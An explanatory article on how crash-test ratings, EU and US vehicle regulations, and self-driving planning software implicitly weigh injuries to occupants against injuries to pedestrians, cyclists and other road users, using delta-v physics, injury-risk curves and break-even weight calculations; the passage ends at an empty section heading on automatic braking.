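# How Vehicle Safety Standards and Self-Driving Software Weigh Harm to People Outside the Car

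## What it means to weight harm to people outside the car

Many decisions about how to build or drive a vehicle reduce injuries to people inside it but increase injuries to people outside it, or the reverse. A heavier car, for example, protects its occupants better but is more dangerous to anyone it hits. Crash-test programmes, regulators and developers of self-driving software all decide how much extra harm to one group they will accept to reduce harm to the other. Few of them state the relative weight they give the two kinds of injury, but their decisions imply one that can often be worked out.

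TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023), the Technical University of Munich's announcement of new planning software, gives the example of a car that comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a truck approaches in the oncoming lane. If the car stays well inside its own lane, it passes close to the cyclist. Moving towards the centre line gives the cyclist more room but leaves less between the car and the truck. The car can also hang back until the truck has gone and lose a few seconds. Human drivers make this choice by feel, many times a week. In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan disputed the view that such trade-offs come up only in freak emergencies, giving lane position and aggressive overtaking as examples of regular driving that changes the risk to cyclists relative to passengers.

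An *occupant* is a person inside the vehicle whose design or software is under discussion. A *third party* is anyone outside that vehicle whom it could hurt, such as a truck driver or a cyclist. A *vulnerable road user* is a third party with no vehicle body around them, such as a cyclist, pedestrian or motorcyclist. These roles depend on which vehicle is under discussion, so to the engineers who built a truck, its driver is an occupant and people in nearby cars are third parties.

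*Expected harm* is the probability of a collision multiplied by the injury it would cause. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision that is certain to cause a serious injury has the same expected harm as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision that would cause the same injury one time in ten. The *harm weight* is how much a unit of expected harm to someone outside the car counts relative to the same unit for an occupant. At a weight of 1, the two count equally. At 0.5, two units of harm to a cyclist balance one unit to a passenger. At 0, the cyclist does not count, and above 1, the cyclist counts for more than the passenger. An *explicit weight* is a number or rule written in a document or program. An *implicit weight* is unstated but follows from what a rule requires or a system does. Philosophers and government panels disagree about what the weight should be.

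### How a driving system picks a path

An *automated driving system* is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as a mapped city in fair weather. It repeats the same cycle several times a second. Perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, speed and type. Prediction software estimates where those objects could be over the next few seconds. A planner then selects a path and a speed. The *driving policy* is the part of the software that turns what the vehicle perceives into steering, braking and acceleration.

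*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), the work behind the Munich announcement, sets out every step of its planner. The planner first generates many candidate trajectories. A neural network predicts the movement of each other road user as a spread of likely positions around a most likely path, and the overlap between that spread and the car's own planned position gives a probability of collision. The planner multiplies this probability by an estimate of the injury, so every candidate has a separate risk figure for each road user. This figure varies along the path, and the planner keeps the highest value. The planner cannot require zero risk, because a car that accepted no chance of collision would never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

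A *cost function* then assigns each candidate a single number. In this planner, as long as acceptable candidates exist, that number is the sum of the costs for risk, discomfort and slow progress, and the car follows the candidate with the lowest total until the next cycle begins. Systems that learn to drive by trial and error instead use a *reward function*, in which higher scores are better. The software drives through many simulated situations and adjusts itself to raise its score. Training can also use penalties alongside the score. Li and Okhrin (2025), for example, trained a driving agent with a penalty that combines the probability of a collision and the severity of the harm.

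With one occupant and one third party, the simplest cost function that contains a harm weight *w* is

cost = (expected harm to the occupant) + *w* × (expected harm to the third party).

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compares three settings of roughly this kind. The "egoistic" function contains only the risk to the automated vehicle, so *w* is 0. The "altruistic" function contains only the risk to others, and no finite *w* reproduces it. The "collective" function averages the two, so *w* is 1. The comparison makes sense only because a collision carries different risks for the two parties. Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that when a cyclist and a car collide, the consequences are much worse for the cyclist than for anyone in the car.

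### From a collision to a number

*Delta-v* is the change of speed that a vehicle or a person undergoes in a collision, and it is a main predictor of injury. For parties A and B with masses m_A and m_B,

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × closing speed.

The closing speed is the speed of one party relative to the other. It is the sum of the two speeds in a head-on crash, the difference when one vehicle runs into the back of another, and somewhere in between at other angles. Geisslinger and colleagues write the general case as √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α), where α is the angle between the directions of travel.

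The mass term comes from the conservation of momentum. If two bodies collide and move together afterwards, their common velocity is the average of their original velocities, weighted by mass. That average is closer to the heavier body's original velocity, so the heavier body's velocity changes less. The size of each body's change in velocity is the closing speed multiplied by the other body's share of the total mass.

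Suppose a 2,500 kg car and a 1,250 kg car collide head-on, each travelling at 50 km/h. The heavy car slows to about 17 km/h, a change in velocity (delta-v) of about 33 km/h. The light car is pushed backwards at about 17 km/h, a delta-v of about 67 km/h. Had both cars weighed 1,250 kg, each would have had a delta-v of 50 km/h. The two delta-vs always add up to the closing speed, here 100 km/h, so lowering one car's delta-v raises the other's by the same amount. This is a *risk transfer*, a change that lowers risk for one group of road users by raising it for another.

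Differences of this size are common. The European Commission notes that one car can easily weigh three times as much as another, and a heavy goods vehicle twenty times as much as a car. If a truck and a car with a weight ratio of twenty collide head-on, each travelling at 50 km/h, the car's velocity changes by about 95 km/h and the truck's by about 5. A collision between the truck and the car passing the cyclist would therefore mainly endanger the car's own occupants.

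Cars outweigh pedestrians and cyclists by an even larger ratio than trucks outweigh cars. When a 2,000 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The car's weight hardly matters, since the pedestrian's speed would change by 46.5 km/h with a 1,000 kg car and 48.8 km/h with a 3,000 kg car. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also notes that even a small car vastly outweighs a person.

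The second step goes from delta-v to injury. Doctors and crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 for no injury to 6 for one that is currently untreatable. A person's MAIS is the grade of their worst injury, and *MAIS3+* means a worst injury rated serious or above. Geisslinger and colleagues use the chance of a MAIS3+ injury as their measure of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculate it with a logistic curve:

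H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area)).

The S-shaped curve stays low at small delta-v, climbs steeply through the middle and flattens out near 1. The coefficient c₁ sets how steep the climb is, c₀ sets where it happens, and c_area shifts it according to which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from a national sample of American crash reports, separately for people inside and outside vehicles.

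Because the curve is S-shaped, a moderate difference in delta-v can produce a very large difference in injury risk. An illustrative curve might have a 50 percent risk at 60 km/h and a c₁ of 0.1 per km/h. On that curve, the people in the heavy car in the head-on crash above, with a delta-v of 33 km/h, have a risk of about 6 or 7 percent. Those in the light car have twice the delta-v, 67 km/h, and about ten times the risk, about 66 percent.

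*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) provides a curve, with coefficients, fitted to 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. The curve uses impact speed, which for a pedestrian is nearly the same as delta-v. The risk of a serious or fatal injury reaches 10 percent at 24 km/h and 50 percent at 49 km/h. The risk of death reaches 10 percent at about 50 km/h and 50 percent at 68 km/h. The pedestrian in the example therefore has roughly an even chance of a serious or fatal injury, including a one in ten chance of dying, in a crash that changes the car's speed by 2 km/h.

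These figures vary considerably with the height of the vehicle's front end. As speed increases from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rises from 9 to 52 percent with a front end as high as the median car's in the sample, and from 11 to 91 percent with one as high as the median pickup's. The sample is small. It also came from databases that overrepresent severe crashes, which Monfort and Mueller corrected for by reweighting the cases to match national statistics. Higher front ends were also associated with a higher risk of death, but that effect was not statistically significant.

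Researchers often compare road users by the speed at which the risk of a serious injury (MAIS3+) reaches 10 percent, a common threshold for a "safe" impact. In *Safe speeds*, Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022) estimated these speeds from German crash investigations. In *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo used German data for people outside cars and American data for people in them.

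| Speed at which MAIS3+ risk reaches 10% (km/h) | Lübbe and colleagues | Campolettano and colleagues | Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 29 | 34 | 24 |
| Cyclist | 44 | 49 | – |
| Motorcyclist | 48 | 49 | – |
| Car occupant, front of another car (closing speed) | 112 | 99 | – |

The ranking is the same wherever the studies overlap, and a person in a car can withstand roughly three to four times the closing speed that a pedestrian can. The exact values are less certain. Monfort and Mueller attribute the gap between the American and German pedestrian curves largely to taller American vehicles, since their curve for a car of median height is close to the German one.

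The choice of sample matters even more for car occupants. Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024), in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, studied belted front-seat occupants of modern, well-rated cars. In head-on crashes, the 10 percent point was about 75 km/h for each car. That figure includes an estimate of crashes that damaged only the vehicles, which the researchers added because their German database holds only crashes in which someone seemed to be hurt. Without that estimate, the 10 percent point was 120 km/h.

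Methods for estimating injury work less well for the cyclist than for the other cases. *Bridging the gap*, by Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues, reports that earlier injury curves for bicycle crashes dealt mostly with frontal impacts and that its newer curve covers most directions. A car that passes too close is likely to brush the cyclist from the side. The delta-v formula fits that kind of contact badly because the car and the cyclist do not end up moving together. It can overstate the force of the contact, and it leaves out the cyclist's fall and any traffic coming from behind.

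### The break-even weight

With expected harm as a number for each party, it is possible to say what a choice between two paths implies. Suppose the planner has two candidates for passing the cyclist. Path A keeps to the lane, with an expected harm of 0.0010 to the occupant and 0.0040 to the cyclist. Path B swings out over the centre line, with 0.0025 to the occupant and 0.0020 to the cyclist. (The 0.0040 might be a collision probability of 0.8 percent times a 50 percent chance of a MAIS3+ injury.) The costs are

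A: 0.0010 + 0.0040*w*

B: 0.0025 + 0.0020*w*

and they are equal when 0.0020*w* = 0.0015, that is, when *w* = 0.75. This is the *break-even weight*, the harm weight at which the two options come out equally good. If the cyclist's harm counts for less than 0.75 of the occupant's, the planner takes A. If it counts for more, the planner takes B. At equal weight B wins, since its total is 0.0045 against 0.0050.

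In general, the break-even weight is the extra harm to the occupant from taking the path that is safer for the cyclist, divided by the reduction in harm to the cyclist. The risks in the example are far too high for a real overtaking manoeuvre, but because the weight is a ratio, dividing all four by a thousand would still give 0.75.

One observed choice limits the weight on one side only. If a car takes path A, its weight is below 0.75, but it could be 0.7 or zero. A second choice can set the other limit. Suppose the same system later gives a cyclist more room when doing so lowers harm to the cyclist by 0.0020 and raises harm to the occupant by only 0.0008. The break-even weight there is 0.4, so the system's weight lies between 0.4 and 0.75, provided it uses the same weight both times. With enough such choices, an analyst can narrow the range without seeing the software.

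The result also depends on whose harm is counted. With two people in the car, each facing the occupant's risk, the extra harm on path B doubles to 0.0030 and the break-even weight becomes 1.5. A planner that counted everyone equally would now pass close to the cyclist. If there is only one person in the car but the oncoming vehicle is a small car instead of a truck, path B also puts 0.0005 of expected harm on that vehicle's driver. The driver is a third party, so *w* applies to them as it does to the cyclist. Path B then reduces the total expected harm to third parties by only 0.0015, and the break-even weight is exactly 1. A calculation that left out the other driver would put the break-even weight too low.

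### Why a real weight is hard to read off

The worked example gives the risks, but on the road the planner has to estimate them. It multiplies its estimate of the collision probability by its estimate of the severity and by the value it places on the harm, and an observer sees only the path the car takes as a result. Suppose a planner values the cyclist and the occupant equally but underestimates the chance of hitting the cyclist by 30 percent. The cyclist's term is then 0.7 of its correct size, which is below the 0.75 threshold, so the car takes path A. The car would take the same path if the planner's estimates were perfect but it deliberately gave the cyclist a weight of 0.7, or if it had the probability right but underestimated the severity by 30 percent.

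Errors in severity of that size can easily arise. By Monfort and Mueller's figures, a pickup whose software used the median car's injury curve would estimate a pedestrian's risk of serious injury at 56 km/h as 52 percent, when it is 91 percent. The pickup would drive as if harm to pedestrians had a weight of 0.57. Ignoring age causes a similar error. With the other inputs at their sample averages, the same formula gives a 30-year-old hit at 40 km/h about a 25 percent risk of serious injury and a 70-year-old about 52 percent. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age out of their harm model, as ethics committees recommend. There are good reasons for that rule, but a planner that follows it understates the expected injury to old people and so implicitly gives them less weight than the young.

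Choosing a measure of injury is also partly a value judgement. A scale based on the chance of a MAIS3+ injury does not distinguish between a bad fracture and a death. Geisslinger and colleagues chose it partly because they did not want software to rank death against lifelong disability. On the American pedestrian curve, increasing the impact speed from 50 to 68 km/h raises the risk of serious injury from a little over half to about 86 percent, and the risk of death from about 10 percent to 50. The faster impact is therefore about 1.6 times as bad by the first measure and five times as bad by the second. Two planners with the same stated weight of 1 could still pass cyclists differently because one counts serious injuries and the other counts deaths.

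The cost function includes more than risk. In the Munich example, the car can wait behind the cyclist, and whether it overtakes depends on the penalty for delay as well as on the cyclist's weight relative to the passenger's. Comfort can also affect the choice. For example, a planner might have a harm weight of 1, correct estimates of every risk, and a penalty for sharp steering that adds 0.0006 to path B's total. The total is then 0.0051 for path B and 0.0050 for path A, so the car takes path A and passes close to the cyclist. An observer who knew the risks but not the steering penalty would infer a harm weight below 0.75.

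## How crash-test ratings divide points between occupants and others

Crash-test programmes publish the points they give for protecting occupants and people outside the car, whereas someone watching a car drive can only estimate how it weighs harm to each group. Euro NCAP (the European New Car Assessment Programme) crashes new cars, tests their driver-assistance features and awards up to five stars to advise buyers. Its ratings are separate from the binding rules on pedestrian protection and braking, which a car must meet before it can be sold.

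### Points and stars

Euro NCAP's current scheme took effect in January 2026. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) gives a car up to 100 points in each of four stages. Safe Driving covers features such as driver monitoring and speed assistance. Crash Avoidance covers systems that brake or steer to prevent a collision. Crash Protection contains the crash tests, and Post-Crash Safety covers features that help rescuers, such as automatic emergency calls.

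In Crash Protection, 80 points are for occupants: 40 for frontal impacts, 35 for side impacts and 5 for rear impacts. The other 20 are for impacts with vulnerable road users, here meaning pedestrians and cyclists. In Crash Avoidance, 30 points are for pedestrian and cyclist scenarios, 20 in frontal collisions and 10 at low speed. Another 60 are for scenarios with cars and motorcycles, and the last 10 are for a car leaving its lane with nobody else involved. The 60 points are hard to split between occupants and third parties, because a car that brakes in time for another car protects the people in both.

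A car's lowest-scoring stage determines its star rating. Five stars require 80 points in every stage, four require 70, and so on down to 40 for one star. In 2026 and 2027 Euro NCAP applies lower thresholds to the two stages that depend most on new technology.

| Stage | Pedestrian and cyclist points, out of 100 | Points needed for five stars: 2026 | 2027 | From 2028 | Weight in the annual ranking |
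|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 0 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 20% |
| Crash Avoidance | 30 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| Crash Protection | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Post-Crash Safety | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 10% |

A car that falls just short in one of the first three stages can make up the gap with up to five surplus points from a neighbouring stage. Crash Avoidance comes between Safe Driving and Crash Protection, so its surplus can count towards either, but points cannot move between those two.

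A car that earned all 80 occupant points and none of the 20 for vulnerable road users would have a Crash Protection score of 80, which is enough for five stars. It would get only four stars because Euro NCAP also has "backstops", rules that cap a car's rating even if it has enough points for a higher one. Under these rules, no body region may be red, the colour for a score of zero. For pedestrians and cyclists there are six regions (three for the head, three for the pelvis and legs), and a region counts as red only if every test point in it is red. All six would be red for this car because it scored no points in any of them.

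A car can avoid that rule with just one test point above red in each region, which could add less than a tenth of a point to its score. A second rule is harder to avoid. A car with fewer than 10 vulnerable road user points also loses the 20 points for pedestrians and cyclists in frontal collisions, which leaves at most 80 points in Crash Avoidance. In 2026 it could still reach the 70 it needs there for five stars. In 2027 it needs 80, so it would have to earn every remaining point, or 75 of them if five could be transferred from Safe Driving. From then on, a car with a dangerous front end has little chance of five stars.

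Perfect occupant scores are an extreme case. A car with 70 occupant points needs 10 vulnerable road user points to reach 80 without borrowing, while a car with all 20 vulnerable road user points needs only 60 occupant points, provided no occupant's body region is red. Within these limits, both kinds of points count equally, so a manufacturer can make up for a weaker result in one category with a stronger result in the other.

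### How a car earns the pedestrian and cyclist points

Half of the 20 impact points are for the head and half for the pelvis and legs. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impacts Protocol* (2026) describes tests that use separate model body parts instead of a whole dummy. For the head, a laboratory fires an instrumented headform at 40 km/h into the front of a stationary car.

The possible targets form a grid over the bonnet, the windscreen and its frame, from 1 to 2.5 metres from the ground, measured along the surface of the car. The laboratory uses a smaller headform, representing children and small adults, for the lower part of the grid and an adult headform for the upper part, which includes the area where cyclists' heads tend to land. At each target, it calculates the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) from the headform's acceleration over a window of up to 15 milliseconds. A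 value below 650 earns a full point, a value of 1,700 or more earns nothing, and values in between earn a quarter, half or three quarters of a point.

A grid can have more than 250 targets, so the manufacturer predicts the result at each one and the laboratory checks a random sample. In the protocol's worked example, the manufacturer predicts a total of 6.25 points for ten targets, but the same targets earn 7.00 in testing, so Euro NCAP multiplies the predicted score by 1.12. The example car scores 7.3 of the 10 head points, although about a fifth of its targets are red.

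The pelvis and thigh are worth 2.5 points each, and the knee and shin are worth 5 together. One impactor strikes the front of the car at about pelvis height and measures the force. A force of 5 kilonewtons or less earns full marks, and the score falls to zero at 6. Another impactor, shaped like a leg, measures how far the thigh and shin bones bend and how far a knee ligament stretches. If the laboratory skips a target, that target receives the worse of the two adjacent results.

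The 30 points in Crash Avoidance depend on whether the car brakes before it hits anyone. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) uses adult dummies that walk or run across the car's path, a child dummy that runs out from behind an obstruction, and dummies on bicycles that cross ahead or ride in the same direction. When a dummy crosses in front of a car driving straight, the score falls as the impact speed rises. When the car is turning at a junction, any contact scores zero. A system that can cut the car's speed by more than 35 km/h also needs evidence that it rarely brakes unnecessarily. Euro NCAP has also added a low-speed test for "dooring", in which an occupant opens a door into a cyclist's path.

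### The people in the other car

The main frontal test also measures what the car does to its crash partner. The car runs into a moving trolley with a deformable face, which stands in for another vehicle. Dummies in the car provide the occupant scores, and the trolley provides a compatibility score. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Modifiers* (2026) defines three measures:

- how uneven the dent in the trolley's face is, since a stiff beam that punches into one spot does more damage than a front that spreads the load
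- how sharply the trolley decelerates
- whether any stiff part of the car pushes 630 mm into the face, which adds a quarter to the penalty from the other two measures

The trolley is the same for every car, so by the momentum formula, a heavier car changes the trolley's speed more. The deceleration measure therefore partly reflects the car's weight.

A car can lose points for the damage it does to the trolley, but it cannot gain any. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at half of the 10 points for the adult dummies in that test, or 5 of the 100 points in Crash Protection. No further penalty applies, so a car with full marks elsewhere in Crash Protection could do as much damage as possible to the trolley and still score 95.

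Euro NCAP divides points very differently for commercial vehicles. Its protocol for them, *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* (2025), assigns 20 of the 40 frontal points to the driver and front passenger and the other 20 to compatibility.

### The annual ranking and the scheme before 2026

Euro NCAP's star ratings do not depend on any weighting between the stages, but its annual "Best in Class" ranking uses a weighted average of the stage scores. Crash Protection counts for half. Vulnerable road users have a fifth of the points in that stage, so their impact tests make up 10 percent of the total and the occupants' tests make up 40 percent. The pedestrian and cyclist scenarios in Crash Avoidance make up another 6 percent. The compatibility penalty can take off at most 2.5 percentage points.

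The previous scheme ran from 2009 to 2025. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, by Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, lists its four areas as adult occupants, child occupants, vulnerable road users and "safety assist" technology. From 2014, adult occupants had 40 percent of the weighted score and the other three areas had 20 percent each. The vulnerable road user area came to include automatic braking as well as impact tests, so its nearest equivalent today is the combined 16 percent. The share for occupant crash protection fell further, from 60 percent to 40. Pedestrians and cyclists now have a smaller share of the total than before, but a slightly larger one relative to occupants. This comparison is rough, partly because the new scheme scores motorcyclists together with cars.

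The change in the star rules probably matters more. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* notes that five stars used to require a minimum score in each of four areas. Vulnerable road users had their own area, so occupant protection could not make up for a bad pedestrian result. Now the impact tests for both groups are in the same stage and share a threshold, and only the backstop and the 10-point rule keep a manufacturer from neglecting pedestrians altogether.

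Australia and New Zealand use the same split. ANCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road Users* (2026) allots 20 points to these impacts, 10 for the head and 10 for the pelvis and legs. Its score sheet matches Euro NCAP's line for line, so the shared total is weak evidence that other experts would have chosen 20 independently.

### The American ratings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, runs its own five-star programme. It released its first pedestrian protection results on 18 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models*, 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. The tests are similar to the European ones and use child and adult headforms, an upper-leg impactor and a full lower limb.

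A yellow box on each model's page shows whether the result is a pass, a fail, pending or "not submitted". The announcement does not include the number of failures, and the "not submitted" label suggests that manufacturers can leave a model out, so the 102 passes are not enough to calculate a pass rate. A pass mark also gives a manufacturer no reason to improve a car that already passes, whereas a slightly softer bonnet can still earn points under Euro NCAP's sliding scale.

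The pedestrian result does not appear to affect the stars, so a car could apparently fail every pedestrian test and keep five stars. In NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), the stars cover frontal, side and rollover tests, and driver-assistance features get check marks. The September announcement likewise lists pedestrian protection separately from the crash ratings.

NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) added automatic braking for pedestrians to the programme and adopted a ten-year roadmap. The new tests were to begin with the 2026 model year, but in September 2025 NHTSA delayed them by a year. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety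 Ratings Program (NCAP)* lists the missing procedures among NHTSA's own reasons for the delay.

A rating that combines occupants and vulnerable road users may be delayed. In August 2026 NHTSA published a notice with a revised roadmap for 2026 to 2035. PolicyRisk's summary of the notice, *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), reports a one-year delay to a planned crash avoidance rating and a two-year delay to the updated crashworthiness, vulnerable road user and overall ratings, and to the new window sticker that would show them. TÜV Rheinland's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Removal of Dynamic Rollover Resistance Test* confirms that these were proposals, and the public had until 16 October to comment. In May NHTSA had also proposed to recognise cars that brake automatically for pedestrians when reversing. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars* (2026) reports that this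 feature, too, would appear as a check mark until a crash avoidance rating exists.

### Are rating points harm weights?

Rating bodies use points as incentives, giving more where they want designers to work harder, whatever they think the people involved are worth. Euro NCAP's 80-to-20 split between occupants and others therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it cares four times as much about occupants.

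Euro NCAP can award different points for the same risk of head injury, depending on where a pedestrian's head hits the car. The A-pillars, the posts on either side of the windscreen, are among the most dangerous places to hit, and few cars soften them. Euro NCAP marks them red by default, but a manufacturer that adds protection, such as an external airbag, can earn up to three points per target there. Ellway and colleagues say the purpose is to encourage protection in those areas. At 40 km/h, a protected pillar with a head injury criterion (HIC) of 1,600 earns three points, twelve times the quarter of a point given to a spot on the bonnet with the same HIC.

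Another jump of this kind occurs at a car's tenth vulnerable road user point, which makes the car eligible for up to 20 points in Crash Avoidance. In the annual ranking, the tenth point can therefore be worth nine times as much as the ninth. Euro NCAP justifies the rule on engineering grounds, saying that soft front ends and automatic braking work better together. The points for protecting occupants don't follow the severity of injuries either. In the main frontal test, the driver's head and neck are worth 1.25 points, the same as the driver's lower leg, foot and ankle. The contrast between cars and commercial vehicles is also hard to explain as a moral judgement, since the people in the other vehicle are equally valuable whether a car or a van hits them.

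However, incentives still affect who gets hurt. Suppose a manufacturer wants as many points as possible and can spend its last bit of budget on one more occupant point or one more vulnerable road user point, at the same cost. The rating makes it indifferent between them. The implicit weight is then the break-even weight for that choice:

*w* = (harm prevented by one occupant point) / (harm prevented by one vulnerable road user point).

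If an occupant point prevents two serious injuries over the life of a model, a vulnerable road user point prevents four, and the two points count equally, then the rating gives an injury to a vulnerable road user half the weight of an injury to an occupant. The weights would be equal only if both points prevented the same amount of harm.

In the European Union in recent years, about 45 percent of the people killed on the roads were in cars and about 28 percent were on foot or on a bicycle. If points were divided in proportion to these deaths, pedestrians and cyclists would have about 38 of the 100 points in Crash Protection instead of 20. If full marks for either group would prevent the same fraction of that group's deaths, each of the 80 occupant points corresponds to 0.56 percent of all road deaths and each of the 20 pedestrian and cyclist points to 1.4 percent. By this rough estimate,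 the rating gives a pedestrian's or cyclist's death 0.4 times the weight of a car occupant's.

That assumption is doubtful. Trucks and buses kill some of the pedestrians, and some cyclists die in falls that involve no other vehicle. A softer bonnet does less good at speeds well above the 40 km/h of the test. If the fraction of deaths prevented by full marks for vulnerable road users were only 40 percent of the fraction prevented by full marks for occupants, the weight would be 1. The estimate also leaves out Crash Avoidance, where pedestrians and cyclists do better. So the 80 to 20 split could be compatible with equal concern for both groups, but only if a good front end saves a much smaller share of the people it hits than a good cabin saves of the people inside.

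A redesign that spares pedestrians adds nothing to a car's American star score, so a manufacturer that cares only about stars would give pedestrian safety no weight. The separate pass mark gives some incentive to protect pedestrians, but only until the car passes. Europe has a similar gap for motorcyclists, who make up about a fifth of road deaths in the European Union. Crash Protection has no motorcyclist test, so a front end that is safer for motorcyclists earns points there only if it is also safer for pedestrians or cyclists.

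## Mandatory vehicle rules and the value they place on outsiders' safety

A manufacturer can ignore a star rating, but it cannot sell a new car that breaks the mandatory rules. European and American rules both require a car to protect its occupants in frontal and side crashes. European law also limits how badly the front of a car may injure a pedestrian, which American law does not yet do.

| Requirement for a new car | European Union | United States |
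|---|---|---|
| Crash tests with dummies inside | Yes | Yes |
| Head-impact limits for the bonnet | Yes | Proposed in 2024 |
| Leg-impact limits for the bumper | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian tests for bull bars | Yes | No |
| Minimum forward view for the driver | Yes | No |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Yes | From 2029, or 2031 if NHTSA's latest proposal passes |

### The European rules

Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's General Safety Regulation, lists what a new vehicle needs before it can go on sale. For pedestrian impacts it relies on UN Regulation 127, a standard that many countries outside the EU also apply. The tests resemble Euro NCAP's, but a car either passes or fails. Headforms strike the bonnet at 35 km/h to represent a pedestrian hit by a car travelling at 40 km/h. The head injury criterion (HIC) may not exceed 1,000 over two-thirds of the test area or 1,700 over the rest. A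 leg test at 40 km/h sets limits on shin and knee injuries.

NHTSA associates an HIC of 1,000 with an 11 percent risk of severe brain injury and an HIC of 1,700 with a 36 percent risk. The American frontal crash standard limits the HIC of adult dummies inside the car to 700, in tests at up to 56 km/h. So regulators accept a harder blow to a pedestrian's head than to an occupant's, even though the pedestrian test represents a slower crash. Much of the difference comes from engineering, because a seat belt and airbag have far more room to slow a head than a bonnet a few centimetres above the engine.

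The General Safety Regulation also extended the head-impact zone to the windscreen and required automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists. Both rules applied to new models from July 2024 and to all new cars from July 2026.

The EU regulates bull bars as "frontal protection systems", whether fitted by the manufacturer or sold separately. A bull bar has to pass leg tests and a test with a child-sized headform at 35 km/h, in which the head injury criterion (HIC) may not exceed 1,000 anywhere on the bar. A rigid steel bar is unlikely to pass. The trade-off is unusually one-sided because a bull bar mostly protects the vehicle's bodywork. Even a regulator that gave very little weight to harm to pedestrians would have little harm to occupants to weigh against it.

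No European rule limits how heavy a car may be or how high its bonnet may sit.

### The American rules

American federal standards cover seat belts, airbags, side structures and roofs. A few help people outside the vehicle, including a requirement since 2018 for reversing cameras. According to a report quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Six Reasons Why SUVs and Pick Ups Are So Deadly* (2024), the United States has no equivalent rule for the view ahead, although UN rules on forward vision apply in more than 50 countries.

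A standard that protects occupants can also increase the danger to people outside the vehicle. In 2009 NHTSA required roofs to withstand three times the vehicle's weight. Carscoops' *The Average New Truck Hood Can Floor Anyone Under 5-Foot-6* reports that many manufacturers met the requirement by thickening the pillars beside the windscreen, which protected people in rollovers but widened the driver's blind spots. The rule shifted risk from occupants to people outside because it measured roof strength without any accompanying measure of the driver's view.

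Annual deaths among passenger vehicle occupants fell from 32,225 in 2000 to 25,536 in 2020, while pedestrian deaths rose from 4,739 to 6,516. In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety*. The difference in standards can explain only part of this, since road design, speed and drinking also affect who dies.

In September 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* proposed a standard for passenger vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) when fully loaded. It would use the same head injury criterion (HIC) limits as the UN regulation, 1,000 and 1,700, and has no leg test. Many cars sold in America already meet these limits because manufacturers sell the same designs abroad. The main exceptions are likely to be large pickups and SUVs built only for the American market, which made up about 22 percent of sales in 2020.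 Even these vehicles could probably comply, since two pickups from the early 2000s stayed within the proposed limits in earlier tests.

NHTSA (2024) estimated that the standard would prevent about 67 deaths a year, or about 1 percent of pedestrian deaths, at a cost of roughly $3 to $4 per vehicle. The share is small partly because many vehicles already comply and partly because NHTSA first subtracted the deaths that automatic braking should prevent. The test also addresses only one kind of injury. In impacts at 40 km/h, about 15 percent of pedestrian deaths involve the head striking the top of the bonnet.

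The proposed test would leave out parts of the tallest vehicles that often injure people. *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing* (Mueller and Jermakian, 2026) examined injuries to pedestrians in Michigan between 2015 and 2024. When the front of the vehicle was high relative to the person, head and torso injuries commonly came from the grille, the headlights and the front edge of the bonnet. With lower vehicles, head injuries came mainly from the bonnet and windscreen. NHTSA had raised the possibility of also testing the grille of large vehicles but left it out of the proposed text.

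In February 2026 the proposal's regulatory history still listed only two notices, both from 2024, and no final rule. NHTSA added pedestrian tests to its consumer ratings in September 2026, but by the agency's own reasoning these are no substitute for a rule. It noted in the proposal that only about 70 percent of vehicles had stability control or reversing cameras while those features were part of the ratings programme, and that only a mandatory standard could cover every vehicle.

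### The automatic braking rule and its delay

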